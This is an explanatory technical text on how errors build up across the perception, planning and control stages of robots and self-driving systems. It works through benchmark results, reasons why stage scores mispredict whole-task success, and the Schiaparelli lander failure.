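The last figure is slightly higher than the 79.4% reported for the same combination in the stair comparison. Perfect perception appears to be worth about 9 points for the policy trained with the detector and about 15 for the policy trained on true objects. An engineer who only swapped the detector-trained policy's input would underestimate what perfect perception could achieve after retraining.

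The opposite mismatch is also possible. Liu and colleagues trained their policy on true text, which had none of a perception model's mistakes. Some of the 22 points they gained from true text might therefore come from the policy not being trained on such mistakes. The table above suggests that this effect can be small, because the two policies did almost equally well with the detector.

Correcting one stage can even make the final result worse. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied a system that writes photo captions in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). One component lists words that fit the photo, a second writes possible captions without seeing the photo, and a third chooses the best caption. They paid people to correct each component's output, so they could substitute corrected outputs without a simulator.

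People found 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory. Correcting the word list alone raised this to 68.0%, correcting only the written captions raised it to 59.3%, and correcting only the final choice raised it to 73.6%. Making all three corrections raised it to 86.9%. The system's designers had expected correcting the word list to help most.

But correcting only the words for activities lowered the score slightly, to 57.1%. In one case, people removed the incorrect word "computer" from the list for a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The captioning system treated a bear with glasses as unlikely and put a person in the caption instead. The corrected list was more accurate, but it described something outside the system's training.

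Retraining the later stage doesn't always solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show that making one model more accurate can make the next model worse, even after engineers retrain the next model. The more accurate output may lack a detail that the next model needs. The next model may also be too simple to use that output, or have too few training examples to learn how. They found such cases in a system that detects cars and pedestrians using depth from two cameras.

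They also describe errors in two inputs that cancel each other. For example, the wrong focal length in Saravanan and colleagues' code places every object about 15% too far to the side. If a depth network also estimated every distance 13% too short, the two errors would cancel and the mug's sideways position would be right:

0.87 × 1.15 ≈ 1.00

Replacing the estimated depth with the true depth would then put the mug 15% too far to the side. The robot might miss more often, and the test would seem to show that accurate depth is harmful. Correcting the focal length alone would also make the sideways position worse. The engineer would have to correct both to get an accurate position at every distance.

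## Whole tasks compared with their parts

Ground-truth substitution needs a simulator or people to supply the correct answers. A simpler check is to test each stage alone, multiply the stages' success rates, and compare the product with the success rate of the whole task.

*I2O2I-Nav*, the test in which a simulated robot travels from one building to an object in another, compares the full task with four separate stages. The researchers scanned 20 real places, including schools, offices and shopping areas, and tested each stage alone in 200 attempts. They then ran 174 full missions without repositioning the robot between stages. Walls block the robot, but it can't slip or lose its balance, so the results leave out most control errors.

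### Four stages in one mission

The best agent uses a vision-language model to direct two trained navigation networks, check their progress and retry failed steps. Its scores on the four separate stages were 45.5%, 76%, 51% and 40.5%, which multiply to 7.1%, but it completed 4.0% of the full missions.

The published percentages fit only one set of mission counts. Of 174 missions, 79 left the first building, 63 of those reached the end of the outdoor route, 33 entered the right building, and 7 found the object. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true success rates that fit each count reasonably well.

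| Stage | Alone | 95% interval | In the mission | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the building | 45.5% | 39–52% | 45.4% | 38–53% |
| Travel outdoors | 76.0% | 70–81% | 79.7% | 70–87% |
| Enter the right building | 51.0% | 44–58% | 52.4% | 40–64% |
| Find the object | 40.5% | 34–47% | 21.2% | 11–38% |
| All four | 7.1% (product) | 5–9% | 4.0% | 2–8% |

The first three stages did about as well in the mission as they did alone, but the success rate for object search fell by almost half. If that rate had stayed at 40.5%, about 13 missions would have succeeded instead of 7.

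If the true rate for object search were the same in both conditions, a difference this unusual would appear in about 3.5% of such experiments, which is below the usual 5% threshold. But with four stages to compare, there is about a 19% chance that at least one would pass that threshold by luck, so the drop is likely but not certain.

The difference between 7.1% and 4.0% is weaker evidence. If the true success rate were 7.1%, 174 missions would produce about 12 successes on average, but they would produce 7 or fewer about 7% of the time. These calculations treat the missions as independent, although many take place in the same buildings, so the real uncertainty is larger.

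### A product that was right by accident

The researchers also tested a fixed chain, which runs the same networks in order and moves to the next when one signals that it has finished. Multiplying its separate scores together gives almost exactly its result in the full mission.

| Stage | Alone | In the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the building | 29.0% | 29.9% (52 of 174) |
| Travel outdoors | 74.0% | 67.3% (35 of 52) |
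| Enter the right building | 14.5% | 28.6% (10 of 35) |
| Find the object | 38.0% | 20.0% (2 of 10) |
| All four | 1.18% (product) | 1.15% (2 of 174) |

The match is a coincidence, because the success rate for entering the building almost doubled in the mission while the rate for finding the object almost halved. If the rate for entering buildings had stayed at its original 14.5% and the other mission rates had been the same, only about one mission would have succeeded. An engineer who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the stages work equally well alone and together.

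Both changes could be due to chance. The increase in the rate for entering buildings is right at the 5% significance threshold. The object-search rate comes from only ten attempts, and its confidence interval runs from 6% to 51%.

Out of the same 174 missions, the better agent reached the final stage in 33 and the fixed chain in 10, a difference far larger than chance would explain. The difference in completed missions, 7 against 2, could be luck. Even in the agent's best case, where it completed both of the missions that the chain completed, the two systems' results would differ on only five missions, all in the agent's favor. If the systems were equally good, all five would favor the same system about 6% of the time.

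### Why object search did worse after the other stages

One possible cause is the robot's pose when it arrives. The search starts from a chosen point inside the building in the separate test, but in the mission it starts wherever the robot stopped after coming through the door, perhaps facing a wall.

The agent also has less time and fewer steps left, because a full mission has the same limits as a single stage: 800 actions, 15 minutes and 50 model requests per episode. A robot that wanders for 600 actions before entering the second building has only 200 left for the search.

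The buildings also differ. The researchers planned 200 full missions but found only 174, partly because small places such as convenience stores offered too few suitable missions. The full missions may therefore include more large buildings, where an object is harder to find.

The 33 missions that reached the search are a selected group. They may involve places with clear signs and wide doors, where finding an object is also easier. In that case, the drop from 40.5% to 21.2% understates the harm done by the earlier stages. The selection could also have the opposite effect, because an office block with an obvious entrance may have dozens of similar rooms. *I2O2I-Nav* therefore treats the product as a reference rather than a prediction or a limit.

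A stage's success rate can change even when no earlier stage hands off to it. In a two-stage test, where the fixed chain had to leave a building and then travel outdoors, it got out in 20.5% of attempts, compared with 29% when it only had to leave. Leaving the building came first, so no earlier stage can have caused the drop. Different starting points and chance are more likely explanations.

Researchers could separate these causes by putting the robot back at each of the 33 arrival poses with a full allowance of time and actions. If success rose to 40%, the limits on time and actions were the problem. If it stayed near 21%, they could move the robot to a better starting point in the same building and test again.

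The simulator also helps by starting the next stage only after confirming that the robot has completed the current one. A real building provides no such check, so a delivery robot that wrongly registers that it has gone outside would try to follow its outdoor route from the lobby.

### Kitchen tasks made of single skills

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in simulated kitchens. A trained network that drives the robot and moves its arm succeeded in 80% of single-skill tests. When a language model used the same network for tasks such as making iced lemonade, each with 2 to 15 subtasks, the robot completed 19 of 100 runs.

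Some drop is expected. By the product rule, a task with n independent subtasks would succeed at a rate of 0.8ⁿ, which is 64% for two subtasks and 3.5% for fifteen. Wang and colleagues calculated 0.8ⁿ for each of the 20 tasks and averaged the results, which gave 41%. Using the average task length of 4.55 subtasks would give 36%, which is too low because short tasks raise the average success rate more than long ones lower it.

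| Tasks | Average of 0.8ⁿ | Original system | After four fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks with 2–4 subtasks | 49.6% | 23.1% | 53.8% |
| 7 tasks with 5–15 subtasks | 25.0% | 11.4% | 34.3% |
| All 20 tasks | 41.0% | 19.0% | 47.0% |

Task length alone therefore doesn't explain the result, because the 95% interval for 19 successes in 100 runs is about 13% to 28%, well below 41%. A success rate of about 64% per subtask, instead of 80%, would give 19% for these task lengths.

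The real loss per subtask may be larger than that, because the language model could retry a failed subtask, and those retries should have raised the rate above 80%. The single-skill score also leaves out the choice of subtask. A network that can pick up any cup still fails the task if the language model chooses the wrong cup.

### Finding the error that ended each run

In each of the 81 failed runs, Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error that the robot never corrected. They compared the expected result of each subtask with the video, the language model's decisions and the true positions of the objects in the simulator. They marked every mismatch as a possible cause.

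They then dropped an error from the list if the robot completed the affected subtask within its next three decisions, or if it corrected the error later in the run. From the remaining errors, they chose the first one that kept the robot from completing the task.

Suppose the mug robot misses the mug, drives to the table with an empty gripper and tries to put the mug down. Under the rule, this counts as a grasping failure, even though the robot also failed to place the mug. If the robot picks up the mug on its second try and then drops it beside the table, this counts as a placing failure.

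An AI model reviewed every failed run three times and suggested causes, and people made the final decision. When three reviewers separately classified 30 of the runs, they all agreed on 26, which shows that people can apply the rule consistently. However, the researchers didn't correct the chosen error and run the task again, so the results don't prove that correcting it would have made the run succeed.

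Of the 81 failures, 17 came from planning errors, 21 from driving and stopping in the wrong place, and 43 from errors with the arm or gripper.

The researchers then added four fixes, one after another, and repeated the same 100 runs. They did not retrain the network.

| System | Success | Runs gained | Runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | | |
| With a plan taken from a demonstration video | 25% | 8 | 2 |
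| And a search through earlier images | 29% | 7 | 3 |
| And repositioning of the base | 40% | 15 | 4 |
| And small corrections to the gripper's position | 47% | 10 | 3 |

The total gain is far too large to be chance. On room layouts that the researchers had not used during development, success rose from 18% to 49%. Among the single steps, only repositioning the base gave a gain that clearly exceeds chance. The fixes mostly worked on the errors they were meant for. For example, of the 15 runs gained by repositioning the base, 11 had previously failed because of driving or a bad stopping place.

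With all four fixes, the robot did slightly better than the 41% that 0.8ⁿ predicts, which is possible because it can retry failed subtasks.

Failures with the arm or gripper rose from 43 to 47, although one fix targeted them. Nine of the 43 runs that had failed this way now succeeded, and the other 34 still failed in the same way. Twelve runs that had failed because of planning or driving now got far enough to fail at handling an object, and one run that had succeeded before now failed at this too. An engineer who looked only at the new total might conclude that the gripper fix had made things worse.

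### Stopping where the arm can't reach

In many of the driving failures, the robot reached the right part of the kitchen but stopped where the next subtask was difficult or impossible. This would often count as a success in a navigation test.

Suppose a navigation test accepts any stop within 1 metre of the mug, and the mug robot always stops between 50 centimetres and 1 metre away, with every distance equally likely. It scores 100%. Its arm can reach 75 centimetres, and it scores 95% on a separate test of grasping mugs within reach. But half of its stops leave the mug out of reach, so the robot picks up the mug in only about 48% of attempts.

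The repositioning fix measures the distance to the object before the arm moves. If the object is within 75 centimetres, the robot goes ahead with the arm movement. Between 75 centimetres and 1 metre, the base moves up to 25 centimetres without turning. Beyond 1 metre, the robot plans a path to a new position. Wang and colleagues took these distances from successful training runs. The check doesn't test whether the arm's joints can make the movement or whether the robot would hit something, so a stopping position can pass and still be unsuitable.

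The fix reduced failures caused by a poor approach or base position from 11 to 1. Removing base repositioning from the finished system lowered success from 47% to 35% on the original layouts and from 49% to 38% on the new ones.

Newer language models have the same difficulty. *RMMBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models that chose each movement of a simulated robot. The best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 88.9% of short tabletop tasks and 58.7% of long ones. When it also had to drive the robot between workplaces, its success rate was 48.9% with an overhead map and 40% without one.

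Some models repeatedly tried to pick up an object that was visible but out of reach instead of driving closer. The simulator reported when a target was out of reach, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the mistake. Li and colleagues attribute it to a poor understanding of what the robot can reach.

The direction a robot faces at the end of one stage affects the next stage, as does its distance from the goal. In *I2O2I-Nav*, the outdoor stage ends when the robot is within 3 metres of its goal, whichever way it is facing. The route leads to the right building but not to its door, so a robot that arrives facing the street has to turn round before it can see an entrance.

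### Home robots that fetch several objects

HomeRobot (2023) and OK-Robot (2024) fetch objects named in ordinary language, using separate components for perception, planning and control. In *BINDER*, Cho, Ahn and colleagues (2025) reran OK-Robot as a comparison for their own system. OK-Robot moved one object to the right place in 23% of trials, two objects in 5%, and three in 3%.

The researchers moved objects or their destinations twice during each task, but OK-Robot relies on a map made before the task begins. These figures therefore don't show how well it works in a tidy, unchanging room.

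Their own system processes a video stream as it works, so it can detect such changes. In 120 trials in an office, it reached the right area in 114, went on to grasp the object in 102, and then placed it correctly in 94. Of the trials that got to each stage, 95% succeeded at reaching the area, 89% at grasping and 92% at placing.

Most of the failures happened after navigation. In 5 of the 12 grasping failures, the robot never tried to grasp, because it couldn't detect the object or find a workable way to hold it. In the other 7, it hit something, missed the object or dropped it. In 5 of the 8 placing failures, it put the object down off-centre. In 4 of the 6 navigation failures, a person stopped the robot just before a possible collision.

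In the office trials, the robot did the same kind of job with one, two or three objects, so the results can be compared by task length. It completed 93% of the tasks with one object, 78% with two and 63% with three, in 40 trials of each length.

Cho and colleagues also measured the average share of objects the robot delivered, whether or not it finished the whole task. This was 88% in the two-object tasks and 85% in the three-object tasks. If success with each object were independent, whole-task success would be:

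0.88² ≈ 77% and 0.85³ ≈ 61%

Both results are close to the observed 78% and 63%. The success rate per object hardly changed with the number of objects in these trials, and most of the drop came from needing more successes in a row. The comparison works because the researchers measured these rates in the same runs as the whole tasks, with the robot's real stopping places and a room that kept changing.

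### Longer routes or harder tasks

In most comparisons of short and long tasks, the tasks differ in more than length. In the kitchen tests, after the fixes, the robot stacked bowls in a cabinet in all five runs but set up a cutting station in only two, although both tasks have two subtasks. It packed identical lunches, which takes 15 subtasks, in one run of five, but failed every run of a sandwich task with six subtasks. With five runs per task these rates are rough, but the number of subtasks is clearly not a full measure of difficulty.

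NavVerse, the benchmark in which agents leave a building to find an object outside, also includes journeys that stay indoors or outdoors. Wu and colleagues divided the routes for each kind of task into three equal groups by length. The best agent, Uni-NaVid, reached 21.1% of objects on the shortest routes, 11.9% on the middle ones and 1.8% on the longest, which were over 28 metres. When it followed written directions, its success rates were 13.3%, 14.0% and 4.7%. Wu and colleagues interpret the drop on long routes as a sign that errors build up during exploration and control.

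For both kinds of task, the drop is too large to be chance, but longer routes differ in more than length. Uni-NaVid found 17.3% of objects in indoor scenes and 4.9% in outdoor ones, so the group with the longest routes may contain more of the difficult outdoor searches. Longer routes also use more of the time allowed. Indoors, each forward action moves the robot 25 centimetres and takes about a second, so a 30-metre route takes about 120 of the 300 seconds allowed, even without a wrong turn.

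Giving another agent the complete correct route raised its success to 100%, so walking that far was not the problem. The test partly guaranteed this result, because the researchers had removed any route that the robot couldn't complete in simulation. Giving the agent only the object's true position, so that it still had to find its way there, raised success from 6.4% to 27.8%.

*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a simulation of Hong Kong built from the city's own 3D maps. In the short navigation tasks, the model can usually see its named destination from the start, while in the long ones the destination is several streets away. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model on both, completed 81.3% of the short tasks and 5% of the long ones. People finished every task within the same limit of 150 steps.

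A long route involves more than a series of short ones. If Luna completed each short walk 81.3% of the time, its chance of completing every walk in a series would fall to 5% after about 14 walks, but the long tasks cover only a few city blocks. They also require a model to use a map, keep track of a destination it can't see, and find another way when the direct route is blocked. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 started crossing a road toward its goal, met an obstacle in the middle and kept trying to walk forward.

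On the same benchmark, harder instructions lowered success over similar distances. In one group of tasks, a model had to work out the destination from a person's request. Ju and colleagues describe these routes as similar in length to those in the short navigation tasks, which named the destination. Luna's success rate fell from 81.3% on the short tasks to 10% on these, and every other model also did worse.

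Distance still has an effect when the kind of task stays the same. When the researchers divided the short tasks into four groups by straight-line distance, success generally declined as the destination got farther away, and the same happened for written directions. Even this comparison isn't perfect, because a distant shop is smaller in the first image and more likely to have a building in front of it.

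## Self-driving software: detection scores and driving results

A self-driving car uses much the same chain as the mug robot, but many of the objects around it are moving, so its software needs extra stages. Detection puts a 3D box around each vehicle and pedestrian. Tracking links the boxes over time to follow each object and estimate its speed. Forecasting predicts where each object will go, and planning chooses the car's own path and speed.

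A small detection error can grow along this chain. The driving software tested in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) estimates an object's speed from the distance between its last two box centres. If the boxes are a tenth of a second apart and one is misplaced by 20 centimetres, the speed is wrong by 2 metres per second. A forecast that assumes constant speed is then off by 6 metres after 3 seconds.

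### Errors ahead of the car and behind it

The usual detection score is average precision. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A detector that reports more doubtful boxes gains recall and loses precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall.

A self-driving car that fails to detect a vehicle far behind it will usually drive no differently, but failing to detect one just ahead can cause a crash. Average precision counts both as one missed object. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that it also gives roughly the same score to a detector that always reports a nonexistent car directly ahead and one that always reports a nonexistent car 30 metres behind.

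They proposed a planner-centred score, which measures how much detection errors change the car's plan. A trained planner gives a probability for each place the car might be over the next few seconds. It does this once with the true objects (P) and once with the detected ones (Q). The score, called PKL, adds up the difference between the two over all time steps:

PKL = Σ D(P, Q), where D(P, Q) = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

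In a simplified example, the planner assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. If the detector wrongly reports a car directly ahead, these probabilities change to 10% and 90%, and D is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If it wrongly reports a car 30 metres behind instead, the plan doesn't change and D is zero.

Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from recorded street scenes. PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast, but the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed, hardly changed. The researchers then chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS ranked two sets of errors differently, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. The workers' answers matched the PKL ranking in 79% of 730 judgements. Some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood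 the task, and the judgements don't show which errors would have caused a crash.

A planner-centred score also depends on the planner. A planner that ignored other cars would give every detector a perfect PKL. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore recommends comparing such scores only when they come from the same planner.

According to *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), standard detection and tracking scores still treat all errors equally. The paper proposes scoring each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision.

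### How well detection scores predict driving

Schreier and colleagues compared detection scores with driving performance in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained eight designs of laser-based detector and saved each halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. Each detector then supplied detections to the same tracker, planner and controller on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

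The table shows how closely each detection score followed the results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

| Detection score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the plan | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision weighted by orientation | 0.74 | 0.89 |
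| Change in the plan's last point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

All five scores were useful, but the two planner-centred ones did worse than NDS and average precision. Those two measure the distance by which the plan changes, so stopping a metre too late counts the same as stopping a metre too early. The researchers did not test PKL, so these results don't refute it.

The ranking of the scores is also uncertain, because with 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.95. Half-trained detectors widened the range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among only the best detectors. All the results come from one planner.

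Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of their routes.

Using these scores to choose between detectors saves a lot of time. Scoring one detector on recorded data took about four minutes, while driving all the routes with it took three days. For all 16 detectors, that is about an hour of computing compared with 48 days.

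A high correlation between detection scores and driving results doesn't give the failure rate. Suppose three detectors score 60, 70 and 80, and the cars using them crash 30, 20 and 10 times per thousand kilometres. The correlation is perfect, but it would also be perfect if the cars crashed 3, 2 and 1 times.

### Forecasting from real detections

Researchers have usually trained and tested forecasting networks on hand-labelled tracks. *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) replaced those tracks with the output of real detectors and trackers, which is the reverse of ground-truth substitution.

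They used a score from *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (Peri, Luiten and colleagues, 2022), which found that simple methods could exploit weaknesses in the standard forecasting scores. A forecast counts as correct only if the detected vehicle is within 2 metres of its true current position and at least one of its predicted routes ends within 4 metres of where the true route ends. Missing a vehicle or detecting one that isn't there lowers the score, which runs from 0 to 1. The table gives results for two forecasting networks on moving vehicles.

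| Source of the tracks | AgentFormer | LaPred |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled | 0.343 | 0.757 |
| True positions, identities from a tracker | 0.317 | 0.730 |
| CenterPoint (laser) | 0.112 | 0.285 |
| VoxelNext (laser) | 0.096 | 0.317 |
| UniAD (cameras) | 0.069 | 0.180 |

Both networks lost more than half their score even with the best detector. Much of this loss probably comes from vehicles the detector missed. The published error counts imply that VoxelNext missed about half of the labelled vehicle positions. Among the vehicles it did find, the share for which LaPred had no good forecast rose only from 11.5% to 16.6%. Those vehicles may have been easier to forecast, for example because they were closer.

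Xu and colleagues compared kinds of error by adding artificial ones to the hand-labelled tracks. Shifting positions by up to 2 metres did the most harm, and swapping the identities of nearby vehicles did little. They never removed a vehicle's current position, because forecasting requires it, so the comparison leaves out complete misses.

Retraining on real detections hardly helped. LaPred's score rose from 0.317 to 0.339 after further training on VoxelNext's tracks. The researchers attribute this partly to perception networks doing better on scenes they trained on. A network that predicts road maps, for instance, scored 94.7 on its training scenes and 62.8 on new ones. A forecaster that learns from the same scenes is therefore trained on milder errors than it will receive later.

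Predicted maps also hurt performance. AgentFormer scored 0.388 with an accurate map, 0.057 with an empty one, and 0.034 with a map predicted from camera images. Retraining with predicted maps raised its score to 0.361, so it adapted to imperfect maps much better than LaPred adapted to imperfect tracks.

Training detection and forecasting together did not clearly solve the problem. UniAD, a network trained this way, scored 0.117 with its own detections. LaPred scored higher with the same detections, at 0.143, although it had trained only on clean tracks. But for the vehicles UniAD detected, UniAD predicted final positions more accurately, with an average error of 3.3 metres compared with 4.2 for LaPred.

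These results are from 2023, and newer detectors may miss fewer vehicles. The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* still called for a benchmark that tests forecasting under realistic perception errors.

### Planners that match the recording and planners that drive

An open-loop planning test compares the planned route with what a human driver did in a recording. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared this with closed-loop driving, in which the planner controls the car, using 1,118 scenes from real traffic in the nuPlan simulator. The open-loop score measures distance and heading errors over 8 seconds. The closed-loop score measures collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road over 15 seconds. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

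| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 59 or 55 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 |

The closed-loop scores are for traffic that reacts to the car. GC-PGP scored 55 in this setting and 59 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so only the 55 is comparable with the other scores.

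Excluding PDM-Hybrid, the three planners with the highest open-loop scores had the three lowest closed-loop scores. PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the lane's centre line and the car's own recent motion, matched the human drivers best despite having no information about other vehicles. When it drove, its small errors built up, and in one example it left the road. IDM, a set of rules more than 20 years old, follows the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. It loses open-loop points whenever it safely chooses a different lane from the human driver.

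PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score can have little to do with how a car drives. It keeps PDM-Closed's plan for the first 2 seconds and uses a network to make the rest more like human driving. This adjustment doubled the open-loop score but didn't change how the car drove, because the controller uses only the first 2 seconds.

All these planners received perfect maps and object positions, so none of the failures came from perception.

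### Better tests on recorded data

Newer tests score what a plan would lead to. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives a network real sensor data, simulates its plan for 4 seconds, and calculates:

score = N × R × (5T + 5E + 2C) / 12

N falls if the car causes a collision, and R is zero if the car leaves the road. T measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap, E measures progress and C measures comfort. This score correlated better with closed-loop results than nuPlan's open-loop score did. But the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes the test as open-loop because the network plans only once.

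*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes NAVSIM v2, which adds a second planning step. Before the test, software creates artificial camera images from positions around the place the human driver reached after 4 seconds, up to 2 metres to either side. The network plans again from these images, and results from the positions nearest the end of its first plan count most. The test can therefore check, without a full simulation, whether the network recovers from being slightly out of place.

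Across 83 planners, this two-step score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-step score. Those planners also received true object positions, so the figure doesn't cover errors in camera perception.

Cao and colleagues examined perception separately, using a network that marks roads, walkways and vehicles before it plans. Replacing real images with artificial ones from the same positions lowered the network's IoU from 46.0% to 37.6%, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. Moving to the new positions lowered the IoU only slightly, to 36.9%, but the planning score fell to 44.2, so the larger drop in IoU came with the smaller drop in planning score.

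Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight methods tested both on NAVSIM and in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The methods ranked in much the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In a separate group of seven methods, distance from the human driver's route did not reliably predict how well a method drove in closed loop.

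The NAVSIM scores are much less informative about how often a car fails. SafeDrive scored 91.6 and SparseDriveV2 scored 92.0, but SafeDrive completed 42% of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation and SparseDriveV2 completed 70%. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's poor result to overly cautious driving, but this is doubtful because two methods with lower NAVSIM progress scores drove better, and the version of Bench2Drive used here scores speed separately.

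### Turning at a junction

The gap can be large on a basic manoeuvre such as a turn. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, late 2026) tested six single-network policies on 269 turns in three simulators built from real driving recordings. The four policies with a score on NAVSIM's second version planned 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns correctly. The table shows how often the six policies completed turns when they drove, under a more lenient rule.

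| Policy | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The six policies averaged 36%. Other traffic was rarely the problem, since nine out of ten failed turns involved no collision with another vehicle. Most of the policies did much better on straight roads.

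The same policy often passed a turn from one starting position and failed it from another, although the two approaches looked alike. To find out why, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Each policy then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it had previously passed, but only when the car was rotated in one direction. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

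Rotating the plans to correct for the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, rescued 7 of garage's 10 failed turns on AlpaSim. Rotating them by the same angle in a random direction rescued none. Recordings of human drivers contain few such errors, so tests on recorded positions rarely reveal this weakness.

### Disagreement between closed-loop tests

Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator. Five of the policies and variants had a home simulator, meaning one that their developers had trained them on or reported results on. These five passed an average of 64% of turns on their home simulator and 36% on the other two. Gao and colleagues' own policy passed half as many turns on Odyssey when they changed the controller.

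An overall driving score can hide these differences. On HUGSIM, garage and WA-JEPA both scored 0.46 out of 1, although WA-JEPA completed many more turns. The score depends heavily on vehicles that the simulator inserts, some of which steer towards the car. The recorded human drive, which can't react to these vehicles, scored 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them.

A car can also avoid collisions by staying still. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the driver-assistance system openpilot on HUGSIM. Openpilot had the best collision score of the seven systems they compared, but it often stalled and completed only 22% of its routes on average.

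Even cameras may make little difference to a planner's score if the test involves little interaction with traffic. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a version of DrivoR without cameras scored 32.2% on part of HUGSIM, a closed-loop test, while the version with cameras scored 36.4%. The gap between DrivoR and planners without cameras was much larger in another closed-loop test than in open-loop testing.

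Tests of dangerous events are harder. NavSafe-∞ (2026) has 280 scenarios covering 28 kinds of event. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. They also report that better open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better results. Another policy, tested in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), succeeded in about 30% of cases.

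The review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) accepts recorded images as evidence for comparing perception systems. For conclusions about driving, it requires evidence of how commands, movement and later observations affect each other. A simulator that provides this evidence may still not predict failures on real roads. Cao and colleagues, for example, have compared their score only with other simulations.

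## Accidents traced stage by stage

Accident investigators start from what a real vehicle did. The best reports list, second by second, what the software estimated, which action followed and where the vehicle went. These reports can show how an error passed through every stage from perception to movement, but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates an error that a later stage corrected in time.

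### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) test lander Schiaparelli entered the atmosphere of Mars. It was meant to slow down under a parachute, release it, and brake with thrusters until it was about 2 metres above the ground.

An inertial measurement unit measured how fast the lander was rotating. Software added up these rotations to estimate the lander's attitude (the direction it was pointing). A radar measured the distance to the ground, and the software combined distance and attitude to calculate the altitude. The software used this altitude to time the parachute release and the thruster shutdown.

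Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, reports the findings of ESA's board of inquiry. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung beneath it about 2.5 times a second. For a moment it rotated faster than the inertial unit could measure, and the unit raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The estimated attitude was off by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

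The error became this large because the flag stayed on longer than the 15 milliseconds the engineers expected. At a steady 150 degrees per second, for example, an error of about 2 degrees builds up in 15 milliseconds, while an error of 165 degrees takes 1.1 seconds. According to the board, the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

The swinging soon died down, but the attitude estimate stayed wrong. This had no effect for almost a minute, until the radar switched on. The software then calculated:

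altitude = measured distance × cos(tilt)

A lander hanging straight down at 3.7 kilometres has a tilt of zero, so its altitude equals the measured distance. With a tilt of 165 degrees, the same accurate measurement gives:

3.7 × cos(165°) ≈ −3.6 kilometres

The software compared the radar's measurements with those of the inertial unit and detected a disagreement that lasted more than 5 seconds. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar fault, and they included no check of the attitude estimate. They had programmed the software to use the radar anyway after a time limit, because the lander could not land without it.

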